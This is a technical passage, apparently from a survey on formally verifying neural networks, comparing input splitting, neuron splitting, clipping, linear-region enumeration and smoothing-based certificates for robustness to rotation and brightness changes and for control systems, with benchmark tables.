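A verifier that only halves segments can't choose these widths freely. In this example it ends with 200 segments, from 0.94° wide near the ends of the range to 0.03° around the upright digit. It computes 399 bounds, because it also has to bound every segment it later splits. That is still a third of the work of bounding 1,200 equal segments.

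The saving grows as the lowest margin falls. With a margin of 0.01 + 0.1|θ|, equal division takes 12,000 segments, while the integral gives about 228. But there is no saving if the margin is the same at every angle. With a constant margin of 0.1, halving produces 2,048 segments and requires 4,095 bounds to be computed, more than three times as many as equal division.

Xiang and colleagues used the same idea to avoid unnecessary subdivision. Their earlier method divided the inputs finely enough to describe the network's whole set of outputs closely, then checked whether that set was safe. The newer method divides a cell only if its output interval overlaps the unsafe region. If an output has to stay below 3, for example, a cell with the interval from 0.5 to 2.4 needs no further division, however loose the interval is. They report that the newer method took 3% to 7% of the earlier method's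 computation on the same problem.

### Choosing which side to cut

With several parameters, the verifier must also choose which side of the cell to cut. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. This guarantees that every side eventually shrinks, as the termination proof requires, but the choice depends on the units. If a cell spans 10° of rotation and 0.2 of brightness, the longest side is rotation when the angle is measured in degrees, but brightness when the angle is measured in radians, since 10° is about 0.17 radians.

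A gradient-based rule estimates how strongly each parameter affects the output. One version multiplies each side's length by the steepest slope of the margin in that direction, which gives a score that doesn't depend on the parameter's units. Suppose a box spans 10 degrees of rotation and 0.2 units of brightness, and the margin changes by at most 0.02 per degree and 3 per unit of brightness. The scores are 0.2 for rotation and 0.6 for brightness, so the verifier cuts brightness. But a steep slope doesn't always mean a loose bound. Linear relaxation is exact where the network is linear, however steep it is, so cutting there doesn't tighten the bound.

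A bound-based rule directly measures the improvement from each cut. One such rule, which Bunel and colleagues call BaBSB, tries cutting each parameter and computes a quick lower bound for each half. It then chooses the cut whose worse half has the highest bound. If cutting rotation gives bounds of −0.5 and 0.2, and cutting brightness gives −0.3 and −0.1, the rule cuts brightness because −0.3 is higher than −0.5. Bunel and colleagues mention comparing the better halves as an alternative, which would cut rotation here and certify one half immediately.

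BaBSB was tested on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise an aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. BaBSB settled 98.4% of 188 properties within an hour each, while Reluplex, the best earlier tool, settled 79.26% within two hours. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB examined about a tenth as many cells as the same program with the longest-edge rule. It spent 1.81 seconds on each cell, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, but its tighter bounds and better cuts reduced the number of cells enough to make it faster overall.

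### The best possible cut

All these rules cut parallel to the sides of the cell, which is often not the best direction. An example is the margin 0.3 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ReLUs have a kink on the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. Cutting along this diagonal makes them linear on each side, so linear relaxation certifies both halves after examining three cells, including the original. If the verifier can only cut parallel to the sides, the first cut gives a lower bound of about −0.03 in each half. The verifier then has to cut both halves again, and it certifies four cells after examining seven.

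For a network with one layer of n neurons, *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) cuts the input region wherever a neuron's input is zero. Every ReLU is linear within each part, so the linear relaxation is exact. However, this can require 2ⁿ linear programs, or more than a billion for 30 neurons. The practical problem is therefore choosing the best single cut.

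Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that finding the two-part division with the smallest actual error is NP-hard. They therefore minimised the worst-case error instead, and derived a formula for the cut that does this. This cut is generally not parallel to the sides of the input region.

They also studied semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter than linear relaxation but takes more computation. Its solution is a matrix, and the relaxation is exact if that matrix has rank 1. For cuts along a given direction, they proved that equal spacing minimises their measure of the matrix's distance from rank 1. In tests on small networks that classify iris flowers, dividing the inputs produced certificates where the undivided relaxations had failed.

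Slanted cuts make it slower to minimize a linear function over a cell. If the cell is a box, finding the minimum takes one pass through the function's coefficients, but a cell with slanted sides generally requires a linear program or a similar calculation. The fastest verifiers therefore keep their cells as boxes and handle slanted boundaries separately.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can split the problem into the two cases of a ReLU instead of cutting the inputs directly, as Marabou does. For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary between the cases is a flat cut through the input space, like the diagonal in the example, but for deeper neurons it can bend.

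Neuron splits have the theoretical advantage that, in exact arithmetic, the procedure always ends, even if the lowest margin is zero. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the verifier has fixed all of them, a linear program solves the remaining problem exactly. However, n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

With few inputs, cutting the inputs usually works better than splitting neurons, because one cut can settle many neurons. In the first two-ReLU example, the cut at zero settled both. If the verifier instead splits the neurons and keeps the range of x from −1 to 1, it has to split the second ReLU in both cases of the first, so it examines seven cases instead of three. Narrower inputs also tighten the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron mainly helps the layers after it.

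With many inputs, a single cut reduces the gap very little. If 784 pixels contribute equally to a gap of 0.6, halving one pixel's range reduces the gap by about 0.0004. BaBSB also computes two trial bounds per input before every cut, or 1,568 for an MNIST image.

For image networks, Bunel and colleagues therefore developed BaBSR, which estimates how much splitting each undecided ReLU would improve the lower bound. It computes all the estimates in a single backward pass and splits the ReLU with the highest one. They tested it on an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, starting with properties that a general-purpose integer programming solver could settle within 100 seconds. BaBSB settled only some of them. A method that split ReLUs but computed the tightest available bounds settled none, because each bound took too long to compute. BaBSR did better than the integer solver on easy properties and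 slightly worse on the hardest ones. On a larger MNIST network, with 4,804 neurons, it was clearly better throughout.

How well input splitting works depends on more than the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built small networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer were highly correlated. On these, both input-splitting methods did worst, and the integer solver did best.

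In the rotation example, the verifier's input is the angle rather than the 784 pixels, so input splitting suits rotation even though the network classifies images. If the perturbation set also includes pixel noise, the verifier can combine splitting the angle with neuron splits inside each segment.

### From ReluVal to α,β-CROWN

ReluVal (2018) was an early verifier based on input splitting. According to Bunel and colleagues, it bounded each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs and split the range of the input with the greatest influence, as measured by gradients. Its successor, Neurify (2018), used gradients to choose which ReLU to split and computed bounds with a linear programming solver. Such solvers became the bottleneck. Bunel and colleagues needed more than five seconds to solve each linear program on the larger MNIST network.

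Later verifiers replaced the solver with CROWN-style linear relaxations, which a GPU can compute for many cells at once. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, such as α in the two-ReLU example, to maximize the bound.

β-CROWN (2021) solved a problem with neuron splits. Suppose the verifier fixes the added ReLU in the example as active, so that x must be at least zero. The linear lower bound is then −0.2 + 0.5x. Its minimum over the whole box from −1 to 1 is −0.7, at x = −1, which doesn't belong to this case at all. β-CROWN subtracts βx from the function, where β is at least zero. Since x is at least zero in this case, the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, it is −0.2 everywhere, so the impossible inputs no longer lower the bound.

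α,β-CROWN combines these methods and can split either inputs or neurons. It accepts any function composed of operations that it can relax, including a controller together with equations for how a machine moves. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of cells simultaneously. This suits control problems, where the inputs are often a few positions, angles and speeds but the property must hold over a large range of them.

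### Clipping away what is already proved

A linear bound that fails to prove the property on a whole cell often still proves it on part of the cell. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shrink cells between splits.

Suppose both inputs of a cell lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier's lower bound on the margin is x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.4. The bound's minimum is −0.4, so it does not certify the whole cell. But it is positive wherever x₁ + 0.5x₂ exceeds 0.4, so only the remaining corner needs more work. In that corner, x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ is at most 0.8. Relaxed clipping shrinks the cell to the box with these limits, which has 32% of the original area. A simple formula gives the limits without another pass through the network.

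Splitting first and clipping afterwards, which Zhou and colleagues call reordering, works better. Cutting the original cell at x₂ = 0.5 and clipping both halves leaves boxes with a combined area of 0.245 instead of 0.32, because x₁ is at most 0.15 in the upper half. For a single parameter, such as a rotation angle, clipping removes exactly the part of the segment that the linear bound verifies.

Complete clipping uses the slanted boundary itself when it bounds the neurons. If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂, its upper bound is 2 on the original cell and 1.2 on the clipped box. Complete clipping finds the true maximum on the unproved corner, which is 0.8. Finding such a maximum is a linear program with one constraint, which reduces to choosing a single multiplier. Complete clipping finds this multiplier by sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier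 at a time. A round of this calculation took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds with similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Besides ACAS Xu, these were lsnc, on the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys, on networks used inside computer systems. The entries give the number of cells in millions and the total time in seconds for the verified properties:

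| Method | ACAS Xu | lsnc | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 7.15, 281 | 142.3, 115 | 4.44, 1,581 |
| Relaxed clipping | 3.12, 151 | 92.4, 99 | 2.69, 1,194 |
| Relaxed clipping with reordering | 2.56, 150 | 66.4, 98 | 2.30, 1,166 |
| Complete clipping | 1.53, 169 | 5.33, 84 | 2.14, 2,846 |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cells, but it was fastest only on lsnc. There it reduced the number of cells by 96%, but each cell took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only about a quarter. On nn4sys it halved the number of cells but took 80% longer than no clipping.

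Clipping made a larger difference on harder control problems. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping didn't finish within three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion cells, and with complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Clipping also works with neuron splits, because each split gives a linear condition on the inputs. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes), it raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN's bounds, and to 131 with stronger bounds. At most 168 properties could be verified, which left many undecided.

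### Competition results with few inputs

α,β-CROWN, with clipping included, won VNN-COMP in 2025. Zhou and colleagues also compare it with other tools, using results from the competitions of 2021 to 2024. The entries give the number of properties verified and the total time in seconds:

| Tool | ACAS Xu | lsnc | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139, 213 | not supported | 22, 168 |
| NeuralSAT | 138, 1,317 | not supported | not supported |
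| PyRAT | 137, 1,484 | 15, 90 | 53, 705 |
| Marabou | 134, 1,342 | not supported | 24, 151 |
| CORA | 134, 1,567 | not supported | 2, 23 |
| NNV | 70, 2,631 | not supported | not supported |
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 138, 281 | 40, 115 | 194, 1,581 |
| α,β-CROWN with relaxed clipping and reordering | 139, 150 | 40, 98 | 194, 1,166 |

The best tools now verify nearly the same number of ACAS Xu properties. nnenum had already verified 139 in 2021, and clipping raised α,β-CROWN's count from 138 to 139. The tools differ more on the other two benchmarks, partly because many don't support them. The times are only roughly comparable, since the results come from different years and each tool's total covers only the properties it verified.

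### Systems that run for many steps

A controller acts repeatedly, and its approximation errors can build up from one step to the next. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply branch and bound to the whole sequence of steps using CLIPPER, a separate tool from Clip-and-Verify. They connect copies of the controller and of the machine's equations of motion, one of each per time step, and compute linear bounds through the chain. The properties they check require the machine to reach a target region, avoid unsafe states, or both.

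CLIPPER can split a neuron in any copy of the controller, or the machine's state at any time step. Splitting the starting state is ordinary input splitting, but splitting a later state has no equivalent for a single network. For example, if a vehicle's position after ten steps lies between 2 and 4 metres, the verifier can analyse the ranges from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 separately. This is sound because every possible trajectory passes through one of the two ranges at that step. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, and chooses the best. Its bounds on the motion use a fixed grid, so if a cut falls between grid lines, the two parts overlap slightly. The overlap makes the analysis somewhat less precise, but the two parts still cover the whole original range.

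Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. Four of the specifications are false, and for those they measured only how well each tool could compute the set of reachable states. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, and the next best tool, CORA, handled eight. For the eight specifications that hold, the times to certify them in seconds were:

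| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 (a mechanical oscillator) | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | failed | 2.4 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | none succeeded |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | none succeeded |
| Quadrotor | 12 | failed | failed | none succeeded |
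| Spacecraft docking | 4 | failed | failed | none succeeded |

CLIPPER therefore certified six of these and CORA five, a smaller lead than the overall count suggests. CORA was also several times faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER encloses the possible states at each step in a box. When the set of states turns, as it does when a vehicle changes direction, an upright box around it includes many states the vehicle can't reach. CORA uses shapes that can turn with the set, while CLIPPER needs more splits to make up for its looser boxes.

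They also compared splitting states at any step with splitting only the starting state, giving both methods 96 parts. On the unicycle problem, splitting at any step reduced the volume of the final box by a factor of 1.4 and took 108 seconds instead of 86. On attitude control, the volume fell by a factor of 1.7, and the time rose from 2,272 to 2,619 seconds.

All these certificates apply to a discrete-time version of each system. They don't cover what the real system does between steps, or the error from approximating continuous motion with discrete steps.

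## Exact division into pieces that need no approximation

A linear relaxation is exact for any ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout a cell. Several methods therefore find where ReLUs switch and split the input region exactly there.

### Linear regions

An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs in a network are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region. Within it, every ReLU that is on passes its input along unchanged and every other ReLU outputs zero, so the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a convex shape with flat sides, called facets.

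To certify a region, a verifier solves a linear program for each incorrect class, minimising the correct class's score minus that class's score. The smallest result is the exact lowest margin in the region, so the bound gap is zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a complete procedure of this kind, which lists the regions layer by layer and then solves linear programs in each.

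Exact division is difficult because the number of regions can double with every added ReLU. The number grows far more slowly when the input set has few dimensions. Twenty ReLUs in one layer cut a line into at most 21 pieces and a plane into at most 211.

### Breakpoints on a straight line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which divides a straight line between two inputs at every point where a ReLU switches. Let α run from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other. In the first layer, the input to each ReLU changes linearly with α. If it is q at the start and r at the end, it crosses zero at

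α = −q/(r − q)

If this value lies between 0 and 1, it is a breakpoint. Between neighbouring breakpoints the layer's outputs are again linear in α, so ExactLine repeats the calculation for the next layer on each piece.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with two ReLUs that process a loan applicant's age and income. As the applicant goes from 20 years and $30,000 to 30 years and $50,000, the input to ReLU A rises from −1 to 2, and the input to ReLU B falls from 4 to −2. The breakpoints are at α = 1/3 and α = 2/3. To make this a certification problem, suppose the margin is the sum of the two outputs minus 0.5:

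| α | Output of A | Output of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The margin is linear between neighbouring rows, so it never falls below 0.5 and the whole line passes. Interval bounds would give −0.5, as in the moving-dot example. If the margin were the sum minus 1.2, it would be −0.2 at α = 2/3. Tests at the start, middle and end would miss this violation, because the margins there would be 2.8, 0.3 and 0.8.

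A ReLU in a second layer can add breakpoints. If its input is A's output minus B's, that input rises from −2 to 1 between the two existing breakpoints and crosses zero at α = 5/9.

With more than two classes, the margin can also bend inside a piece, where a different class becomes the runner-up. On each piece, the margin is the minimum of several linear functions, one for each other class. Such a minimum can have a peak but not a dip, so its lowest value is always at an end of the piece. Checking the margin at the breakpoints and the two ends of the line is therefore enough to determine whether it stays positive along the whole line.

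For l layers of d ReLUs each, the number of pieces along a line grows at most in proportion to dˡ. Real networks produce far fewer, because most ReLUs never switch along the line. On three CIFAR-10 networks, lines from a black image to a test image had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces on average. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons, but over an hour on large ImageNet networks.

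On an ACAS Xu network, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an approaching aircraft. They found a range of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, but a weak one on either side of that range. Their sampled points had all fallen outside it. ExactLine computes in floating point, so its breakpoints can be slightly misplaced, and a certificate must allow for this small error.

### Why this does not settle rotation

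Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, and changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. In both cases the altered images lie on a straight line, so ExactLine can decide robustness over the whole range. Clipping pixel values at black and white only adds breakpoints to the path.

The rotation path is curved because each pixel's brightness changes nonlinearly with the angle. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 at 4°, 0.5 at 4.5° and 0.6 at 5°. At the midpoint of the straight line between the 4° and 5° images, its brightness is 0.4. Except at the two ends, the images on that line are blends of two rotated digits and generally not rotations of the original. A verifier could bound the distance between the path and the line and subtract an allowance for it from the margin, but the allowance would reintroduce a bound gap.

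### Searching a ball region by region

GeoCert, from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), computes the exact distance from an image to the nearest input with a different class. Neighbouring linear regions share a whole facet, and for almost all choices of weights exactly one ReLU switches there. GeoCert can therefore find all of a region's neighbours by switching one ReLU at a time.

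GeoCert starts in the region that contains the image and puts that region's facets in a queue, ordered by distance from the image. It repeatedly removes the nearest facet, enters the region behind it and adds the new region's facets to the queue. It also queues parts of the decision boundary, where the correct class ties with another, and stops when it removes one of them.

Suppose the starting region has facets at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from the input. GeoCert crosses the facet at 0.3 and finds a decision boundary at 0.6 and another facet at 0.8. It then crosses the facet at 0.5 and finds only a facet at 0.9. The decision boundary is now closer than any remaining facet, so the certified radius is exactly 0.6.

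This works because any straight line from the image to an unvisited point must leave the visited regions through a facet in the queue, so that facet is at least as close to the image as the point is. No unvisited point is therefore closer than the nearest facet in the queue, and the distance to that facet is a valid certified radius at every stage of the search.

A Lipschitz constant can shorten GeoCert's search. If the margin is 2 at a point 0.3 from the input and the constant is 4, a line from the input through that point cannot reach the decision boundary before a distance of 0.3 + 2/4 = 0.8. GeoCert can order its queue by this larger distance instead of 0.3, which postpones regions where the margin is high and still finds the exact radius.

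In 2019, Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. With 70 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds to find an exact ℓ2 radius, and an integer programming solver took 4.0 seconds. The exact radius averaged 1.555, while a fast incomplete method proved a radius of only 1.289 in 0.01 seconds. With 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds and the solver 5.8. GeoCert had the advantage of giving a useful result when stopped early. On a network where neither exact method could finish within five minutes, it always proved a larger radius than the solver.

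### Distances without optimisation

GeoCert solves an optimisation problem to find the distance to a facet. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by extending each facet to an infinite flat surface. For a surface w·z + b = 0, the ℓ2 distance from the image x is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, which a GPU can compute for many surfaces at once.

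The method checks a fixed radius ε. It starts in the region containing the image and queues every neighbour whose facet, when extended, comes within ε of the image. The extended facet is never farther away than the facet itself, so the method cannot skip a region it needs, though it may visit some unnecessarily.

To prove this, Fromherz and colleagues suppose that the ball contains a violation p and draw the straight line from the image to p. The whole line lies inside the ball and passes through finitely many regions, entering each only once because the regions are convex. Every crossing between regions is within ε of the image, so when the method visits a region on the line, it also queues the next one. It therefore reaches every region on the line, including the one where the margin first falls to zero. The decision boundary there is within ε, so the method cannot return "robust".

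When the method finds a decision boundary within ε, it computes the closest point on the extended boundary and runs the network on that point. If the class differs or is tied, the ball contains a violation. If the class is unchanged, the point lies outside the region where that boundary applies, and the method returns "unknown".

Suppose the image is at (0, 0), the radius is 1, and a neighbouring region contains only points with x₂ ≥ 0.5. In that region the decision boundary is x₁ = 0.8. The closest point on the extended boundary is (0.8, 0), which is outside the region. The closest boundary point inside the region is (0.8, 0.5), at a distance of 0.94, so the ball contains a violation. If the region began at x₂ = 0.7, the closest boundary point inside it would be 1.06 away, and this boundary would cause no violation. The method tests the same point (0.8, 0) in both cases, so it cannot distinguish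 them.

The search can continue after an inconclusive boundary, in case another region contains a clear violation. On four MNIST networks with 100 images each, this reduced the number of "unknown" answers from 40 to 15.

### What the number of regions does to the cost

Both methods have to visit every linear region that overlaps the ball, except where GeoCert's Lipschitz constant lets it skip some. Fromherz and colleagues compared them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, with 100 images per network and a limit of two minutes per image. The times are medians:

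| Network | Hidden neurons | Fast Geometric Projections: seconds | Unknown | Timed out | GeoCert: seconds | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 0.012 | 4 | 1 | 11.0 | 9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 120 | 0.174 | 5 | 7 | 78.9 | 42 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 120 | 6.7 | 3 | 37 | over 120 | 73 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 180 | 7.4 | 3 | 37 | over 120 | 80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 2,000 | 0.057 | 7 | 0 | over 120 | 50 |

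Verification time depends on more than the number of neurons. Two of the networks have 120 neurons, but the faster method took almost 40 times as long on the one with wider layers. The network with 2,000 neurons was among the quickest to verify because its training had pushed the boundaries between linear regions away from the training images, which left fewer regions in each ball. Similar training made a convolutional CIFAR-10 network quick to verify at a radius of 0.1. The method settled all 100 images, with a median time of 0.058 seconds per image, but the network was both correct and provably robust on only 27 of them.

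These networks were small even in 2020. Verifiers for image networks have since relied mainly on neuron splits, so one cell can contain a huge number of linear regions. In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) kept the division into linear subproblems and studied how training can reduce the number of regions.

Listing regions is still common in control problems, where the network has only a few inputs. It is used, for example, to check barrier functions, which mark the edge of a safe set of states that a machine must not leave. *SEEV* (2024) verifies these functions exactly by listing activation patterns. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) visits only the regions that the edge of the safe set passes through, moving from one to the next across shared facets. This search finds all of them if the edge is connected,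 but if the edge had two separate parts, a search that began on one could miss the other.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) lists all the regions in parallel to prove that a controlled system is stable. It notes that just counting the regions is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. But in its experiments, solving the regions separately was much faster than reasoning about the whole network at once.

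### Transformations with finitely many images

Some programs rotate an image by moving each pixel to its new position and rounding the coordinates to whole numbers, without blending pixels. Rotating the image through a range of angles then produces only finitely many images, so a verifier can run the network on each one. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presented VeriVis, a program that does this for rotation and 11 other transformations.

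A pixel's rounded position changes only when its circular path crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. The pixel ten columns to the right of the centre moves to a new row at 2.9°, when it has shifted by half a pixel, and to another at 8.6°. VeriVis collects these critical angles for all pixels and sorts them. The image doesn't change between neighbouring critical angles, so one run of the network certifies the whole segment without approximation.

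For rotations of up to 2° either way, an image 100 pixels wide has at most 8,370 critical angles, and one 224 pixels wide has at most 95,496. The count grows roughly with the cube of the width, because a wider image has more pixels and they travel along longer arcs. By the same reasoning, rotating an MNIST digit by up to 30° either way without blending would produce fewer than 3,000 different images.

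In 2017, checking these small rotations took 715 seconds per image on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. Across ten images, the network's answer changed at an average of about 25,000 angles per image. Combining the rotations with 200 brightness levels would give about 19 million versions of each image, which would take about 40 hours to check at the same speed.

VeriVis needs no access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also test five commercial image-recognition services. Because it runs the deployed program itself, its results include that program's rounding errors. For changes in brightness, its exhaustive check found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based attack.

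Bilinear interpolation makes enumeration much harder. If the program rounds the blended pixels to 256 brightness levels, the number of images is still finite, but every change of level in any pixel adds another image. In the running example, the network receives the blended values without rounding, so enumeration cannot cover the path.

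## Covering a transformation range from sampled points

When a program rotates images by blending pixels, a verifier cannot run the network on every rotated image, but it can use a limited number of them if it can prove that the network's result on each one also holds at nearby angles.

### One evaluation for each segment

Suppose the margin at some angle is m and changes by at most K per degree. The margin then stays positive at every angle less than m/K degrees away, so one ordinary evaluation certifies all of those angles. If the margin of the rotated "3" is 1 at 0° and K is 0.2, the evaluation certifies all angles between −5° and 5°. If the margin at 8° is 0.8, a second evaluation certifies the angles between 4° and 12°. The two segments overlap, so together they cover every angle between −5° and 12°.

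For two samples d degrees apart with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin anywhere between them is at least

(m₁ + m₂ − K·d)/2

In 1972, Piyavskii and Shubert independently built an optimisation method on this bound. The method is branch and bound with a very simple way of bounding each gap. It repeatedly takes the gap with the lowest bound and evaluates the function at the point where that bound is lowest. Suppose the margin is 1 at 0° and 0.6 at 12°. The bound for the gap is (1.6 − 2.4)/2 = −0.4, reached at 7°. If the margin at 7° is 0.7, the bound is 0.15 in both new gaps, so the whole range from 0° to 12° passes.

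If the margin is m at every angle, each sample certifies a stretch of 2m/K degrees, so a range of length D needs about K·D/(2m) samples. Halving the margin doubles the number of cells, as with interval bounds, but each cell takes only one run of the network instead of a verification run.

### Proved and estimated constants

One way to prove a value for K is to multiply a bound on how fast the margin can change per unit of distance between images by a bound on how far the image moves per degree. If the first bound is 1,000 and the second is 1.5, K is 1,500 per degree. Covering the range from −30° to 30° then takes 45,000 evaluations, even if the margin is 1 everywhere. The first bound is often far larger than 1,000 when it is computed from the weight matrices of an ordinary network.

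DeepGO, a tool that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published in 2018, applies this kind of search to neural networks but estimates the constant by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between samples by a factor greater than 1. A smaller constant lets the search finish much sooner, but the samples can miss a narrow dip with steeper sides, like the one that Uddin and colleagues hid between grid points. The result is therefore a proof only if the estimate is high enough.

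GeoRobust, the program in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), uses a search method from 1993 that needs no value for the constant. The method divides the parameter space into boxes, evaluates the network at their centres, splits every box that could contain the lowest margin for some value of the constant, and repeats. GeoRobust can handle several geometric transformations at once, and it took seconds to find the worst transformation of an ImageNet image for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network.

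GeoRobust guarantees that its search converges to the worst case, which requires only that a Lipschitz constant exists. After a finite number of evaluations, the lowest margin found is an upper limit on the true lowest margin. To stop the search there and certify the image, the verifier would still need a proven value for the constant.

Proven constants are much easier to obtain for pixels than for networks. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses such constants for its piecewise linear pixel bounds and a conventional verifier for the network.

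Randomized smoothing provides a proven constant for the classifier too, without analyzing the network. If p is the probability that a noisy copy is classified correctly, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so it stays positive within a distance of 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's formula gives the same certified radius when pB is set to 1 − pA.

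### Balls around rotated images

In TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), Li and colleagues use these radii to cover a range of rotations:

1. Rotate the image by N evenly spaced angles, including both ends of the range.
2. Compute a certified radius for each rotated image by randomized smoothing with pixel noise. Every rotated image must get the correct class. Let R be the smallest of the N radii.
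3. Prove that every other rotated image in the range lies within some distance M of one of the N images.

If M is less than R, the N balls contain every image on the path. Because σ is the same throughout, the certificates all apply to the same smoothed classifier and together cover the whole path.

The quantity that M has to bound is the interpolation error. Writing x(θ) for the image rotated by θ, and θ₁, …, θ_N for the sampled angles, it is

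max over θ of (min over i of ‖x(θ) − x(θᵢ)‖₂)

The inner part is the distance to the nearest sampled image, and the outer part finds the angle where that distance is greatest. Comparing the greatest distance with the smallest radius is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if, between each pair of neighbouring samples, the error were less than the smaller of their two radii.

The balls also contain images off the path. If R is 0.12 and M is 0.05, the certificate holds for every rotation in the range followed by any pixel noise with an ℓ2 norm below 0.07.

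TSS can also add a brightness change of up to b without sampling any more angles. It adds random brightness shifts, with standard deviation σ_b, to the noise that defines the smoothed classifier. A shift of b then counts as a distance of b·σ/σ_b at right angles to the rotation error, so the condition becomes

R > √(M² + (b·σ/σ_b)²)

One certificate is enough for a change in brightness alone. The smoothing noise consists only of random brightness shifts, and the certified radius is in units of brightness. With σ_b = 0.4, for example, a vote probability above 84% certifies all shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction. This works because two brightness shifts in a row are equivalent to a single shift by their sum. Rotations don't combine this way because each one interpolates pixels, so TSS uses pixel noise and a cover for rotation.

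### Measuring the gaps without running the network

To bound the interpolation error, TSS samples n inner angles in each interval between neighbouring outer angles, including both endpoints. It then computes the squared distance from the image at each inner angle to the images at the two outer angles.

Between two neighbouring inner angles, the squared distance exceeds the average of its two measured values by at most L times the spacing between the angles, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the squared distances from one outer image are 0.0008 and 0.0010 at the two angles, and L times the spacing is 0.0016. At any angle between them, the squared distance is then at most 0.0025, so the distance is at most 0.05. TSS uses whichever of the two outer images gives the smaller bound, and takes M from the largest bound across the range.

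The proven constant L follows from a formula that adds up one term for each pixel and colour channel. The term is twice the pixel's distance from the centre, times the largest brightness difference within any square of four pixels that its source point passes through, times the highest brightness among those pixels. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Otherwise, parts of the image could suddenly enter or leave the frame as the angle changes, and no finite constant would be valid.

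Like DeepG's inner subdivision, these calculations do not involve the network, but each outer angle can take up to 10,000 runs of the network. With N = 556 and n = 200, the outer angles need at most 5.56 million runs. Reaching the same precision with a single level would take about 111,000 outer angles and up to 1.1 billion runs. M depends only on the image, so a verifier can compute it once and reuse it for any network.

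Li and colleagues varied N and n on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10° either way, combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. The error bounds and the times to compute them are averages per image, and the last three columns give the share of images certified at three noise levels:

| Outer angles N | Inner angles n | Error bound | Seconds | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
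| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 | 70.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 1.97 | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.90 | 1.2% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.27 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

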